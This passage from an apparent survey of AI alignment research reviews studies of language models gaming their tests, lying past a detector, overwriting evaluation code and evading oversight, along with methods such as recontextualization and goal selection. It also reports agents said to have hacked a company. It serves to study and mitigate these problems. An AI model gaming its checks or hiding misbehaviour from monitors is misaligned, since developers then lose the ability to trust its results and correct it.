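The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all come from the same attempts by the same model. Each way of counting makes an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but a model may well cheat on tasks it could have solved. Counting it as success treats finding the trick as proof of the skill the task was supposed to measure. Leaving out the attempts that cheated assumes the remaining data are a fair sample, but they weren't, because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data.

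METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more. That model might have better propensities, or it might have learned to evade monitoring, and a low rate of detected cheating would fit either explanation. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

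*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents seemed to focus mainly on getting a test's scorer to accept their cheats.

Researchers can avoid METR's difficulty by building tasks where they can check the real result separately from the score. *Countdown-Code* describes a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the program that tests its answer. The environment records both whether the tests passed and whether the mathematics was right, so researchers can measure how often the model games the tests. In experiments, models could learn gaming during supervised fine-tuning, before they received any reward, when as little as 1 per cent of the demonstrations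 contained it. A model may therefore learn gaming from demonstrations even if the developer removes every flaw from the reward.

### Honest answers that taught gaming

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to construct a counterexample to the plausible idea that rewarding only honest solutions, and removing dishonest ones from the examples, will make a model honest. Turner, whose 2022 essay argued that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, had suggested that perfect labels might still teach the wrong thing.

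They used short programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to contain a special rule for the wrong one, and they counted any such program as gaming. The data came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in these steps:

1. They generated solutions under a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that took a special rule, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. Under this prompt, 28 per cent of solutions gamed the tests.
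2. They sampled ten solutions for each problem and selected honest ones. A second filter removed any gaming that was left, and they then inspected the data by hand.
3. They removed the system prompt, so that each honest solution appeared to answer an ordinary request, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

In one problem, the wrong test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. In its written reasoning, the model identified the error and considered a conditional rule to get around it. It then decided to implement the correct logic first, and its program returned the true minimum. Because the program did not exploit the wrong test, the solution stayed in the training data, along with the reasoning that led to it.

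On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, gaming fell, as expected from training on honest work. So the increase came from pairing these responses with a prompt that did not call for them.

The update rule suggests how this can happen, because the reasoning counts towards a response's log-probability just as the program does:

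log π(reasoning, program | x) = log π(reasoning | x) + log π(program | x, reasoning)

Training raises both terms. Reasoning of this kind becomes more likely after an ordinary request, which had seldom prompted it before (the first term), and an honest program becomes more likely after such reasoning (the second).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's reasoning turns to gaming the tests in 5 per cent of attempts. It games them in 50 per cent of those attempts and 2 per cent of the others, so its overall rate is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.4 per cent. After training, its reasoning turns to gaming in 30 per cent of attempts, and it games the tests in 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. The overall rate is now 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 1 = 6.7 per cent. The model games the tests less often in each kind of attempt, but more often overall because its reasoning turns to gaming in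 more of them.

By the same arithmetic, training should have the opposite effect on a model that already reasons about gaming often. If it did so in 60 per cent of attempts before training, its starting rate would be 0.60 × 50 + 0.40 × 2 = 30.8 per cent, and training that left it with the same habits as the first model would lower that rate to 6.7 per cent. Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions.

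| Model | Gaming after training, compared with before | Compared with training that kept the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose, with the strongest effect | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

Azarbal and colleagues had included the other models to test a rival explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output although nothing in the text seems to express it. They reasoned that this effect would largely fail to carry over to a model with a different starting point. In every model, removing the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the full explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

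They also report that training on the honest solutions without the prompt that asked for gaming produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on solutions that all gamed the tests. This comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a commenter objected, the ordinary training kept that prompt, so the model could have learned to game the tests only when told to.

### How much the experiment proves

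Readers of the post wondered whether the labels were perfect, since a language model had done much of the filtering. Azarbal replied that the dataset had only 146 examples, few enough to check many of them by hand, and that these checks had caught two or three gamed solutions the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked between an honest program and a gamed one. That version needed no judge, which answers most of the worry about mistaken labels.

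Azarbal and colleagues stress that the training and test problems came from the same distribution, which distinguishes their result from goal misgeneralization. The responses came from different distributions, however, because the researchers removed every response that gamed the tests during training and removed none at test time. One commenter argued that this filtering is itself a change of distribution. Another suspected that it favours problems on which gaming is awkward, so that mentioning gaming without doing it is the closest a response can come to gaming. Choosing among ten attempts per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since a problem that often invites gaming can still supply an honest solution.

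The most useful missing experiment would be to train the model on the honest programs alone, without the reasoning. This would show whether gaming rises because of the reasoning or because of something in the programs themselves. Several readers asked for this control, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. So far, the evidence that the reasoning is responsible is circumstantial. When the researchers had another model classify the reasoning in the data, 50 per cent of responses mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them and 20 per cent identified one as incorrect. Azarbal judged seven of ten randomly drawn responses fairly innocent.

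Turner took the result as support for his view of reward. As he read it, the researchers had reinforced the right choice made for the wrong reasons, and those reasons grew stronger. A commenter distinguished this from the more modest claim that training a model to write about gaming can make it game more. The update made the written reasoning in the training data more likely through whatever change in the weights achieved this most easily, which needn't have strengthened the computation that originally produced the words. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim fairly well, but gives much weaker evidence about reasons that a model never writes down.

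Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game their tests today. They had to create the mismatch between prompts on purpose, and they confirmed the effect only in one coding task and its multiple-choice variant. They are concerned about any other training that leads a model to reason more about gaming, since even a perfect detector of gamed answers might not stop the habit from growing.

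### Keeping the reward and changing the prompt

If removing an instruction to game the tests can teach gaming, adding one might prevent it. A larger team tried this in Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. In *recontextualization*, the model writes a response y to one prompt, x, and the algorithm updates the weights as though the response had answered another prompt, x′:

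θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(y|x′), where the model wrote y in reply to x

In ordinary training, x and x′ are the same. In the experiment with honest answers, x asked for gaming and x′ did not. Recontextualization reverses this, so x discourages the misbehaviour or is neutral about it, and x′ is more permissive. The scoring of the response, r, does not change.

The food company could use this to counter its raters' weakness for careful-sounding answers. It would ask the assistant not to exaggerate risks, score the answers with the same flawed reward model, and then update the weights as though the request had been "Sound as cautious as you like." An exaggerated answer might still earn a high reward, but the update would tie exaggeration to a request that allowed it. If a plain answer scored well, the update would train the assistant to answer plainly even when allowed to exaggerate. Ordinary users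 give no such permission, so the assistant should exaggerate less with them.

One experiment used requests that came with an easily gamed criterion, such as the presence of certain keywords. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 answers to each request, then fine-tuned the model on the answers that scored best by that criterion. When they used the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them, gaming increased, even if the prompt discouraged it. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, gaming fell below its original level. A general invitation to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the particular trick, so a developer may not have to foresee each trick, but still needs some idea of what kind of misbehaviour the reward encourages.

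In a harder test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a reward model built from examples that scored 2 for a lie that a lie detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. Taken at face value, these scores give lying an average reward of 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d, where d is the probability that the detector catches a lie. At the detector's actual rate of 70 per cent, that average is −0.1, so the truth scores higher. But if the model learns to lie in ways that the detector catches less than a third of the time, it will score higher on average than an honest model.

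To measure what they wanted, the researchers also computed a true reward, which was the training reward but set to zero for every deceptive answer. All the recontextualized versions they report scored higher on it than ordinary training, even when ordinary training included an instruction to be honest. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model could also prevent deception, but it limited the reward gains from training.

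Recontextualization lost its advantage when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies. Ordinary training then cut deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent of answers, and recontextualized training cut it to 6.0 per cent. The true reward was 1.90 with ordinary training and 1.71 with recontextualization. Correcting the reward is still the better remedy where possible, but developers often can't do it, for example when human judgments favour flattery and there is no obvious way to collect judgments that don't.

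Recontextualization also slightly weakened the models' ability to follow instructions in some tests. It trains a model on honest answers to prompts that told it to lie, so the model may learn to follow prompts less closely. The researchers also suspect that the benefit could fade over long training runs, though they had not seen this happen.

The version at the 2026 ICML conference reports that the method prevented models from learning several kinds of gaming, including *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) and writing special rules for incorrect tests. In another setting, the method kept models from overwriting the function that evaluates their code, which is similar to replacing the clock.

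In the experiment with 50 answers, the researchers chose the winning answers before any weights changed. Ordinary and recontextualized training could therefore use the same answers with the same scores and differ only in the prompts that preceded them. Ordinary training made gaming more common, while recontextualized training made it rarer. A complete record of every answer and its reward would not have been enough to predict whether gaming would increase or decrease.

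### When gaming spreads

Gaming is a bigger problem if learning to exploit one test leads a model to misbehave elsewhere, and *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* gives evidence that it can. Fine-tuning on examples of gaming that did little harm raised the rate at which models successfully gamed tasks where gaming did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. In a separate test, fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of gaming that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the less capable GPT-4.1-mini.

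These tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to carry over from one to another. The models had also learned to game from demonstrations, which teach misconduct rather directly. *Steering RL Training* raises a related concern about studies that use prompts to induce gaming. It introduces a coding environment where a model can overwrite the tests and can learn to do so without being prompted or taught to game.

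Anthropic studied the question in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to train its released models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models that learned to game the reward also misbehaved in other ways. They also found that changing an instruction altered this effect, even though the reward stayed the same.

The second finding fits earlier work on *inoculation prompting* by Wichers and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples with an undesirable property and added a request for that property to the training prompts. The models were then less likely to show the property under normal prompts. Recontextualization was developed alongside this work. It differs mainly in using the model's own newly generated responses and in discouraging the behaviour while the model writes them.

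A plausible explanation is that an instruction changes the meaning of an act. If the user asks the model to pass the tests by any means, writing a program with a special rule for the wrong test follows the request. Without that instruction, writing the same program deceives a user who wanted working code. A language model's training text describes both obliging and dishonest programmers, so a reward of 1 for the same program may strengthen different tendencies in the two cases. None of these experiments examined the networks' internals to check whether this happens.

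Whatever the mechanism, rewarding the same action under different prompts can have different effects on a model's later behaviour. An audit of Anthropic's reward function alone would have found the same flaw under either instruction. The auditor would have had to read the prompts to anticipate that the misbehaviour would spread differently.

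## Ways of stating a goal directly

In those experiments, a few words of instruction changed what was learned from a reward, but the learning still depended on the reward. People who want to specify an AI system's goal explicitly usually hope to go further and have the system pursue a goal because somebody has stated it.

The term "explicit specification" covers four different practices. A developer can write an objective in code, write principles and train a model on them, give a system a goal in words when it runs, or find a concept that the system has already learned and make that its goal. Nearly all of these practices involve prediction or reward, though at different steps.

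| What the developer states | Example | What applies the statement | Where prediction or reward still acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objective in code | A formula for the cost of a route | The program that chooses, or one that computes a reward | Nowhere in a hand-written planner, but in every update if the code supplies a reward |
| Principles for training | Claude's constitution | A model that writes, revises or scores training responses | In every update that the principles influence |
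| A goal in words at run time | An instruction to give plain advice about food | The trained model | Beforehand, in teaching the model to follow instructions |
| A concept already learned | A network's concept of human flourishing | Whatever links the concept to the choice of actions | Beforehand, in forming the concept, and afterwards if learning continues |

### Objectives in code

A route planner is a simple example of a program with a directly stated goal. Its programmer writes a formula that scores each route, such as minutes of travel plus the price of any tolls, and the program searches for the route with the lowest score. Nobody has to ask whether the planner has learned to avoid tolls, because it uses the formula itself to choose the route.

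In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the code that returns 1 when a program passes its tests is part of the training setup, and the trained network doesn't contain it. Sutton and Barto write, in a textbook Gabriel quotes, that the reward signal defines the good and bad events for the agent. This is true of the problem the developer sets, but the trained network may pursue different events, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

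Nobody knows how to write "correct food safety advice" as a formula. Gabriel adds that the choice of method may restrict which values a developer can encode. He doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits utilitarian theories. Rights fit less well, because they limit what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain.

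Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for each satisfied user and −100 for revealing a patient's medical record. Revealing the record increases its total reward if doing so satisfies at least 101 more users. A bigger penalty raises the number of users needed, but a right is supposed to hold however many users would be satisfied by violating it. Gabriel mentions methods that add hard constraints to the optimisation. Somebody must specify these constraints fully in advance, and even then the methods tend to satisfy them only approximately.

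### Written principles in training

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses written principles to train a language model. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. These judgments are used to train a reward model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this training applied only one randomly chosen principle at a time.

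The first stage therefore trains the model by next-token prediction, and the second by reward. The principles appear in the prompts for revising and judging, much as the scoring instructions for Olmo 3 went to the judging model.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, introduced in 2024, is meant to teach a model to recall a written policy and reason from it. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy in a model's prompt and has the model reason its way to an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out poor results. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers together. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judging model uses the policy to score answers. It doesn't see the reasoning, which avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that only looks good.

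Azarbal and colleagues also removed a prompt before training, and their model gamed its tests more often. Here the developer wants the model to carry over the habit of thinking about the policy when nobody has mentioned it.

The documents have since grown longer. Anthropic's present constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* each cover a wide range of situations, and the *Model Spec* also ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses using the model and end users for when they conflict. A long document still doesn't settle how much each consideration should count. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Constitutions to Control* that even detailed principles leave considerable latitude in what training ends up rewarding.

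To reduce that latitude, Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria. They drafted it with Claude Opus 4.7 and then revised it over several passes. Each of the 329 criteria has a definition, a scale, guidance for the grader and the passage it came from. About 60 per cent of the criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful. A higher score must always mean more of one particular behaviour, so feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate criteria instead of opposite ends of one scale.

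A response's reward is the weighted sum of its scores. To set the starting weights, the researchers had a model rank responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted weights that reproduced the rankings. They used only 89 of the criteria, since many of the others rarely or never came up in their experiments. The model they were about to fine-tune did both the scoring and the ranking, so the reward depended on how that model already interpreted each criterion.

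The food company could do the same with two criteria, accuracy and needless warnings. Suppose the rankings overrate caution, so both criteria get a fitted weight of 1. The invented scores below are for three answers to the question about the grainy honey.

| Answer | Accuracy | Needless warnings | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's safe. Warm the jar if you want it runny." | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
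| "It's probably fine, but if in doubt, throw it out." | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| "Throw it away." | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

With the fitted weights, the hedging answer scores higher than the plain one. A developer who reads the weights can see why, and can make the plain answer score higher by changing the sign of one weight. An ordinary reward model might contain the same fault, but she would find it much harder to locate. Gaebler and colleagues found an incentive for sycophancy in their own fitted reward and corrected it this way.

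The highest-scoring answer to each prompt then becomes a training example, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that answer. A sentence in the constitution influences the choice of answer through a criterion, a score and a weight, but the model trains only on the chosen answer.

Some criteria can't be scored from one response. If a user writes, "I'm sure this rice has gone off," and the assistant agrees, it may be flattering the user or it may be right. For sycophancy and discrimination, the grader compares the response with fresh responses to an altered prompt, such as one without the user's opinion. If removing only the opinion changes the advice, the opinion probably influenced it. This comparison relaxes the assumption that reward depends on a single action, and it can distinguish two rules that give the same answer to the original question.

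A developer can tell from a readable reward what training favoured, but not what the model learned. For example, an assistant trained on the plain answer about honey might learn to give correct advice, or it might learn to reassure people about any food that comes in a jar.

### Rules and explained values

Whoever writes the principles can phrase them as rules or explain the values behind them. The food company might write, "Tell people to discard cooked rice that has been out for more than two hours." Or it might write, "People rely on your advice to avoid getting ill, but if you warn them needlessly, they will waste food and learn to ignore the warnings that matter."

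The rule is easier to check. Two graders will seldom disagree about whether an answer follows it, and a user can't easily talk the assistant out of it by describing how cool his kitchen is. Anyone can also predict what the assistant should say about rice, but the rule doesn't cover honey.

The explanation covers honey, and it rules out always telling people to throw food away, because it gives a reason against needless warnings. This is its main advantage when several concepts fit the same examples. But it leaves the assistant to decide how much food is worth wasting to avoid a small risk of illness, and a persuasive user can use it to argue that the purpose of the advice favours an exception in his case.

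Anthropic's constitution mostly explains its reasons but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. This combination makes sense where a few mistakes would be so serious that predictability matters more than judgment. Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule about recommending professional help could teach a model to protect itself, which is another argument for explaining the reasons.

But an explanation affects training only if it changes some of the responses, appears in the reasoning the model learns to write, or is part of the text the model trains on. If the company answered the same thousand questions about old rice twice, once using the rule and once using the explanation, and the responses were identical, fine-tuning on either set would produce the same model. The explanation would help only the company's staff, even if it described what the company wants better than the rule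 did.

### Goals given at run time

A developer can also put the goal in the system prompt without changing the model's weights. The food company could use its sentence about saying plainly when food is safe, while another company gives the same model a different goal. Bell, Zhang and colleagues note that for many commercial models, this may be the only method available to the businesses that deploy them.

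A model acts on a goal stated in its prompt because earlier training taught it to do what prompts ask. Reward taught the model this general habit rather than the particular goal, and the model may have learned the habit imperfectly.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues train the habit directly. Their models write a draft, criticise it against a list of principles in the prompt, and then revise it if necessary. Training has two phases:

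1. The model being trained writes drafts, and a larger model criticises and revises them. Each prompt comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. The researchers fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns the format.
2. Reinforcement learning then improves the quality. Simple checks reward the right format and penalise excessive length, while a judging model compares the revision with the draft, and the draft with what the model would have written before training.

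The comparison with the old draft prevents the model from earning reward by writing bad drafts and repairing them, which it could do if revisions only had to beat drafts. The researchers also kept back some principles for testing. The trained models beat ordinary system prompts on these principles, which they couldn't have learned individually during training. Still, the judge applied the principles in every training comparison, so a model would have earned much the same reward for following the listed principles as for writing what the judge would take for following them.

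Stating a goal in words also raises the old problem of literal obedience. Gabriel finds fairly clear agreement among researchers that an agent shouldn't follow instructions extremely literally. They don't agree beyond that, because a person's intention can differ from what is good for him. If a user with a weak immune system asks how to make soft cheese from raw milk, his intention is clear enough, but an assistant that follows it may harm him.

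### Choosing a goal after learning

In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd coined the name *goal selection from learned knowledge* for an idea that several people had proposed separately. A developer lets a system learn concepts by any method that works, then chooses one of those concepts as the system's goal. Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. You could show it many kind acts and hope it doesn't settle on something similar but importantly different. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and say, "That!" If it knew some of your language, you could use the word "kindness."

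Set out in premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Learning to predict builds richer concepts than learning from reward does.
2. Picking out a concept that a system already has is easier than building that concept through reward.
3. A developer can pause the learning after the concepts have formed but before the system is able to resist.
4. The developer can then make the chosen concept govern what the system does.
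5. So it is better to let the system learn first and choose its goal afterwards.

To support the first premise, Herd contrasts a prediction error, which carries detailed information about what happened, with a reward, which is a single number for how well things went. If a model gives each actual next token a probability of one in eight, each token supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so a 200-token passage supplies 600. A pass-or-fail reward for a response of the same length supplies at most 1 bit on average. Much of the information in the text concerns wording and spelling, and this rough calculation doesn't show that the resulting concepts match ours, but it helps explain why a network would learn what food poisoning is from text and not from a score. Herd adds that the human brain seems to work similarly, building concepts through prediction and selecting among them through reward.

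The rest of the argument depends on how a developer would identify the concept and connect it to action, and the methods in Herd's three examples are quite different.

#### Byrnes's plan for brain-like agents

Steve Byrnes's proposal is for a future system that learns somewhat like a human brain. One part produces thoughts, including plans, and another part, the critic, gives each thought a value that determines whether the system acts on it. Byrnes compares his proposal to what happens when someone you greatly admire tells you that the moon is wonderful. You start to like everything connected with the moon, from trading cards to space travel, although nobody has rewarded you for collecting the cards.

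The developer would train the system until it understood human language, evoke the concept of human flourishing, and record which parts of the network became active. Herd's companion essay, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, describes the next step as setting the weights that run from those parts to the critic. In a simple version, the value of a thought is then:

V(thought) = Σ aᵢ · wᵢ

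Here aᵢ is how strongly the thought involves concept i, and wᵢ is the value of that concept. The developer sets w to a high number for human flourishing and to 0 for everything else. A plan to recharge the system's battery would still score well as part of a larger plan to help people.

Byrnes admits that the recording step could pick out the wrong concept. If the developer records what becomes active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", that activity might represent someone saying those words in a video. Suppose it does, and the developer gives it a value of 10. A plan to cure a disease involves the recorded concept at a strength of 0.2, and a plan to film people talking about flourishing involves it at 0.9. The plans have values of 2 and 9, so the system chooses to film.

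Byrnes would check the concept by studying when the network uses it and what it connects to, which gives the developer more evidence than behaviour alone. This may not be enough for a goal such as "I am being helpful", because a system that was only pretending to be helpful would behave the same as a helpful one while the developer was recording.

Byrnes called the plan "mediocre" in its title and never claimed that it would work. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still listed it as an example of one of his two "sketchy plans".

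#### Wentworth's retargeted search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) assumed that trained networks form much the same concepts as people do, and that they contain a general search process, a part that takes in a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. If so, a developer with very good *interpretability* tools, which let researchers work out what a network is computing, could find the intended concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

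If the method worked, it would remove the problem of *inner alignment*, which is getting the system's own goal to match the one the developer chose. The developer would still have to choose the right goal, a problem known as *outer alignment*. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where choosing a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

Readers mostly questioned the second assumption. One argued that a system can't consider 10^100 plans and pick the best. It might consider ten, or a million, so most of its intelligence would lie in coming up with plans. If training had shaped that ability for the old goal, changing the goal at the end would accomplish little. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts for judging positions are about winning. If you asked it to have as many pawns as possible, most of those shortcuts would be useless.

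Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, you can estimate the distance between two points by ignoring the walls, and the estimate helps whichever point you want to reach. He added that people can switch goals easily, and described a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first reader came to accept that a network could work this way, but still expected trained systems to depend more on specialised skills. The exchange did not settle whether the assumption holds, and a developer who relied on it would need to find the search process in the actual network.

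#### Goals in words for language-model agents

Herd's third example is a *language-model agent*, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make plans and carry them out. Its developer writes the goal in ordinary language, for example to pursue human flourishing first and to make money second, and needs no access to the network's internals. The model's knowledge of the language supplies the concept.

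This is also a goal given at run time, so Herd's category overlaps with system prompts. It is the only one of his three examples that developers can readily use today. The assistant-like models that usually run such agents learned to follow instructions partly through reward, although Herd describes this example as having no element of reinforcement learning. He accepted in a later comment that training of that kind is helpful. His claim holds for the choice of goal, which needs no new reward, but the model's pursuit of whatever goal it receives may depend on rewards from long before.

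#### Why Constitutional AI doesn't count

Herd leaves Constitutional AI out of his category, even though it uses a model's understanding of written principles. He says the principles do select from what the model has learned, but they affect the trained system only through reinforcement learning. He does not mention the fine-tuning on rewritten answers. By contrast, Byrnes's edit would override whatever goals the earlier rewards had produced.

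Constitutional AI is excluded because only the judge is given the stated goal. The sentence "choose the less harmful answer" selects a concept in the judge, and the system in training has to reconstruct that concept from the judge's preferences. This holds even if the judge is a copy of the same model. The copy can apply the intended concept perfectly while the trained model learns a rule that agrees with the copy's judgments only on the training questions.

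### Objections to choosing afterwards

The contrast with reinforcement learning may be too sharp. A commenter pointed out that if reward mostly shifts a pretrained model among its existing tendencies, reinforcement learning also selects goals from learned knowledge. Herd agreed, and wondered whether he should have called his idea "explicit goal selection". In his view, human feedback selects something like "do things people like in these contexts", a poorly specified goal.

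An idealised model shows when this matters. Suppose that training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the pretrained model. If two tendencies, A and B, earn rewards r_A and r_B, the best policy changes the odds between them like this:

odds of A to B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the pretrained assistant gives correct advice nine times as often as advice that merely sounds careful. If both earn the same reward, the exponent is 0 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, so pretraining in effect determines the mix. If the raters score careful-sounding advice 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the odds of careful-sounding advice rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and it makes up about 45 per cent of the answers. Reward can therefore be a decent way to choose among learned concepts unless the raters favour the wrong one, which is when naming the intended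 concept can help most.

The chosen concept may also fail in situations unlike any that shaped it. In familiar cases, the things people associate with flourishing, such as health, freedom and pleasure, tend to go together. A powerful system could create situations that have some of these without the others. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because they consult their own moral reactions when they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, so the concept seems easy to apply to anything. A system that has the concept without those reactions may apply it in ways people would find absurd.

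Herd replies that concepts learned from language should generalise better than goals built from rewarded examples, because the words around a term help to fix its meaning. He also prefers a more modest goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me", which is easier to identify than human flourishing and lets people correct mistakes. Byrnes expected readers to object that current language models already make sensible judgments about strange scenarios. He thought such scenarios were less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Some commenters raised the objection anyway, and Byrnes told one of them that today's models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human text, but that he expects imitation to matter less in later systems. The commenters may well be right about today's models, but their evidence comes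 from cases fairly close to the training data. An assistant that has read about honey will probably handle an unusual cheese, but that doesn't show how well it would judge societies that nobody has yet imagined.

Even a well-chosen concept may change. A network's concepts depend on one another, so if any part of the network keeps learning, the pattern that the developer labelled "human flourishing" may come to mean something different. Freezing the whole network would prevent this but would leave the system unable to learn about the world. Byrnes has considered freezing only the part that assigns value. The system would then keep assigning value to the same pattern, but the pattern's meaning could still shift, and he compares the result to building on sand.

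Wentworth expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training. Herd expects people to keep direct control of such systems, partly because no one can fully know a network's concepts. These precautions are sensible, but they change the proposal, because a developer who must keep checking and resetting the goal hasn't finished specifying it and depends on the system continuing to allow those corrections.

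### Understanding a goal and adopting it

The last and oldest objection is that a system may understand what its developers want without being guided by it, like the assistant that knew why honey keeps but told people to throw it out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared such a system to people, who don't give up contraceptives when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

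Language models led people to argue about what such warnings had originally meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had written a well-known essay about a wish-granting device. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building, you wish for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out. A safe wish would have to include a long list of other things you value, such as her being alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

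Then GPT-4 arrived, and it would plainly have known not to throw anyone's mother out of a building. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that part of the problem was easier than they had thought. He separated three achievements that people tend to run together:

- The system understands human values, in the sense that it could predict what people would approve of.
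- Developers have a usable function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgment about as good as an ordinary person's.
- The system cares about those values and acts on them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. His claim was about obtaining a function that people can use to judge outcomes. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. He thought MIRI's older writings had presented such a function as hard to obtain, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

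Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting a goal into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values makes this harder, he argued, because a complicated goal leaves more to get wrong. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned.

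One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. An essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explains why the timing matters. Bensinger asked why programmers couldn't just tell an AI to become friendly once it was clever enough to know what "friendly" meant. He answered that they would have to write that instruction in code at the beginning, before the AI could understand it. By the time it could, it would already be pursuing whatever they had actually written.

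Pretraining reverses this order, because a language model understands the sentence before anyone gives it a goal, as Herd's proposal requires. Bensinger's argument is therefore weaker against language models than against the systems he had in mind, at least as an argument about writing the goal down. It still applies if later training gives a model a different goal, because the model could then understand the developer's sentence but have no reason to follow it.

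Critics also questioned whether Barnett's function was good enough. One remarked that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is an equally short specification of what is good, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Soares argued that the hard part had always been finding concepts that stay worth pursuing when a powerful system pursues them with all its ability, not everyday moral sense. Another commenter objected that GPT-4's answers are a proxy, since training shaped them to win approval, and that a strong optimiser would find the outcomes GPT-4 wrongly rates as good.

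Part of this disagreement is about the word "values". Barnett meant the judgments people give when asked. Some of his critics meant the judgments people would reach after long and ideal reflection, which no model can look up. Barnett seems right about the first meaning. Developers now use language models as judges in this way, and the rubric made from Claude's constitution would be impossible without them. His critics are right that such a judge may fail under heavy optimisation, as the earlier experiments with flawed rewards suggest.

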